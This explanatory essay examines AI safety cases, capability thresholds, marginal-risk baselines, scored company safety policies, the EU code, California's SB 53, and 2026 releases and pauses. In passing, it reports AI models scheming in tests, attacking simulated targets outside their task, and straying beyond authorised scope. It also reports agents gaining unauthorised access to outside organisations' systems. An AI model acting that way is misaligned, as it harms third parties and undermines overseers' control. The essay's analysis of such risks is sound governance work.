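Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers reduced the chance of harm at every stage of its design, and testing whether it survives a bird strike is only one of many checks. AI safety cases mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers didn't find it doing anything dangerous. They contain little about earlier decisions, such as which training data the developer used or whether it chose a design whose reasoning people can't follow, or about what happens after release. In other industries, engineers keep a hazard log, which records every known hazard and what they are doing about it, and they revise the safety case until they retire the system.

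One example is AISI's cyberattack template, which supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly with evidence but includes no argument that the evidence is sufficient. Reviewers need that argument most, because a model that fails 50 test attacks might succeed at the 51st, or when someone gives it better tools.

In their example, Feakins and colleagues start from the claim that a frontier system will not have a catastrophic impact. They divide it into claims about two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the developer must supply evidence from development, release and later use. To reduce the weapons hazard, the developer would first consider what dangerous material is in the training data, then train the model to refuse harmful requests, then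 add further safeguards. A named person would have to accept any remaining risk.

This is a clear improvement on testing at the end, but it doesn't settle how much remaining risk that person may accept. Feakins and colleagues note that if extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it would rule out every model, and they suggest ALARP to avoid this. But British regulators apply ALARP together with an upper limit on risk, and nobody has set one for AI. They also treat test results as if they measured risk. They cite work by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. Those rates may not hold in ordinary use.

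Other critics doubt that safety cases suit frontier AI at all. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers developed them for mature systems, and that they become less useful when hazards are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A persuasive case can't rule out a hazard nobody has identified, so it may create false confidence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing safety cases encourages bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Nimrod supports his worry, but the Nimrod team's worst failure was leaving the hazard analysis unfinished. A company that gathered evidence without writing a safety case could make the same mistake, with less chance of anyone noticing.

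In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. This would answer part of the criticism, because a developer would have to make its argument while it could still change the training. The safety case would also cover harm a model might do before release. It would be hard to write, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to predict the model's abilities from earlier models and show that its safeguards would still work if the model turned out more capable than predicted.

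### Capability thresholds in place of risk limits

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The agreement let them define the thresholds by probability of harm, model capabilities or in other ways, and most chose capabilities. For example, a company might require stronger safeguards once a model can seriously help someone make a biological weapon.

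Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies could base these thresholds on a decision about how much risk is acceptable. They argued that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to make that decision.

Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. Analysts estimate that 100 groups attempt one each year, and that each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly risk without AI is then

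100 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 1,000.

A model that all the groups can use may therefore raise each group's chance of success by no more than a tenth. If safeguards keep nine in ten groups from getting any help, the model may double the others' chance of success. The developer would find the test score that corresponds to a 10% improvement and use it as its capability threshold. For a model that scored above it, the developer would have to show that its safeguards kept the added risk within the limit.

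The inputs to this calculation are hard to estimate. If 1,000 groups are trying instead of 100, the same limit allows an improvement of only 1% without safeguards. It is also hard to know which test score corresponds to a given improvement in a real attacker's chances. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to make such estimates less arbitrary. Analysts use historical frequencies, past cases and expert advice to estimate what the risk would be without language models, and then estimate how much the models add. The method has to change for loss of control, because that risk doesn't exist without AI systems.

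Without a calculation of this kind, reaching a capability threshold shows only that a model could help cause harm. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that companies' thresholds often ignore circumstances that affect the risk, such as who the likely attackers are. Some companies treat a threshold as a point to stop development or withhold a release, while others treat it as a point to add safeguards and continue. Many companies leave out a safety margin for errors in their tests.

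Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies mostly accept risks one at a time, with no stated rule for the total. If a company accepted five separate risks of catastrophe, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, the combined chance would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. Adding risks is harder when the harms include deaths, financial losses and violations of people's rights, and there is little agreement on how to do it.

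### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to a risk that already exists. This makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a new model protects nobody if anyone can already get the same help from a search engine or a free model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this comparison for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and the strictest evaluation for those that exceed the best closed models. But it warns that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm will follow, because users may later remove an open model's safeguards by training it further.

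The larger problem is that the baseline moves with each release. Suppose each new model adds 10% to the risk from the best existing one, and every company considers that acceptable. After ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start, and after 25 it is nearly 11 times. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparing new models with existing ones could lead to this kind of exponential growth in risk. The railway principle GAMAB prevents this by requiring that a new system carry no more overall risk than the old one.

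Companies use different baselines. Some compare a model with human performance or with their own previous model, and others with what competitors offer. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind added a provision to its policy in 2025 allowing it to consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding on a release. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a dangerous ability that a rival already sold might not count.

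The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends some flexibility because a company with fixed thresholds could lose business to less careful competitors. That disadvantage is real, but it is a reason for governments to bind all companies to the same limit. A regulator could measure the total increase in risk from a fixed starting point, such as the years before general-purpose models, and use marginal risk only to compare options for a particular release.

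### How the company policies score

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored 12 companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best overall score was 34% and the median was 18%. The table also gives scores for risk tolerance, meaning how well each company defines the maximum risk it will accept, and for a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short.

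| Company | Overall | Risk tolerance | Halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% |

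A company could define its risk tolerance by a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1% chance a year of more than $500 million in economic damage, but no company gave both. Meta scored highest because it named the outcomes it wanted to prevent for each kind of risk, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and set no acceptance criteria for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Hardly any company described asking regulators or the public how much risk would be acceptable.

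The exact percentages are open to some doubt because the graders made many subjective judgements, and SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. The scores also measure what companies promised in these documents, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety report, despite committing to share its test results. Anthropic has since replaced the May 2025 policy that they scored. However, the absence of any stated probability is easy to check and hardly depends on the graders' judgement.

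They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54% overall, with 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore copy risk committees and audits from each other or from banks, but none has a good method of setting an acceptable risk that the others could copy.

### Four current sets of rules

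The European Union has gone furthest towards regulating how AI developers decide which risks are acceptable. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). For each of the main large-scale risks, a developer that signs the code must define measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on what models can do, and explain why those tiers are appropriate. It may continue developing or offering a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, which may mean adding safeguards or restricting, withholding or withdrawing the model.

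The code also requires the safety margin that many company policies lack. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin must allow for tests that underestimate a model, safeguards that people get around, and improvements after the assessment. But the developer chooses the tiers, so two companies could accept quite different levels of risk and both comply. The code's main advantage over a voluntary policy is that the developer must give its reasons to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge them.

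In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It now publishes risk reports and plans for improving safety in place of the fixed commitment.

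The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the world may be no safer. Anthropic also published its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. But under the new policy, the risk Anthropic accepts depends partly on how close its rivals are. A British nuclear operator must stay within the limit on risk to its neighbours even if another company's reactor is worse.

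OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI can release a model at the High level only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and a model at the Critical level also needs such safeguards during development. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide and can accept the remaining risk. A board committee can reverse their decision. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

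Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses capability levels to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0, from September 2025, was vaguer than its predecessor in several places. The earlier version gave the example of an AI system that doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 referred only to "substantially accelerating" research from historical rates. It also replaced the names of the councils that review decisions with "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can't tell who accepts the risk.

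The EU code is therefore the only one of the four that obliges a developer to justify its acceptance decisions to a public authority.

### Fifty deaths and a billion dollars

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only listed kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. Anthropic used the same figures in a draft bill in October 2026.

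These figures define a catastrophe and determine which dangers a large developer must address in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. They don't permit a developer to cause 49 deaths or $900 million in damage. If a model contributed to 20 deaths, the accident wouldn't count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but the victims' families could still sue under ordinary law.

The figures don't set an acceptable risk of larger disasters either, because they include no probability. HSE's criterion for major industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it treats the risk as intolerable if the frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. An industrial site can therefore fail the test before any accident happens. SB 53 sets no equivalent limit for AI developers.

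SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a developer doesn't follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a company that promises to "consider" a pause is harder to fine than one that promises to pause.

Companies define disaster very differently. In the policies that Stelling and colleagues examined, xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that destroyed $50 billion of property could be a catastrophe under Californian law but fall below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

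### Releases and pauses in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks under its policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its first model at that level, and it began the release two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full abilities in that area.

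The release was compatible with OpenAI's framework, which allows even a Critical model if OpenAI decides that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A Critical rating describes what a model could do without safeguards. It is easy to confuse with an unacceptable risk in British practice, where an owner must reduce such a risk or stop, whatever the benefits.

Tests by AISI suggest how much depends on that decision. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release version of the model, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 such attacks, about three runs in 1,000 under the same conditions would still include an attack. The simulations were designed to reveal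 dangerous behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but they can't show how much lower.

OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A capability threshold alone would not have led to this decision, because the problem was the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities.

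Several companies' agents also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during training or testing in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' cyber abilities, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused training, testing and other use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, except for work it had specifically exempted.

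The pauses are evidence that company policies can constrain what companies do, because the pauses delayed valuable work and no law required them. They also show why a rule that applies only at release comes too late, since the harm occurred during training or testing. Safety cases before training would address that gap if someone outside the company could reject them.

OpenAI committed to resume training its latest models only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). No American regulator has to agree before it does so. By contrast, California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits after the company's accident in San Francisco, so Cruise could not decide on its own to put its driverless cars back on the road.
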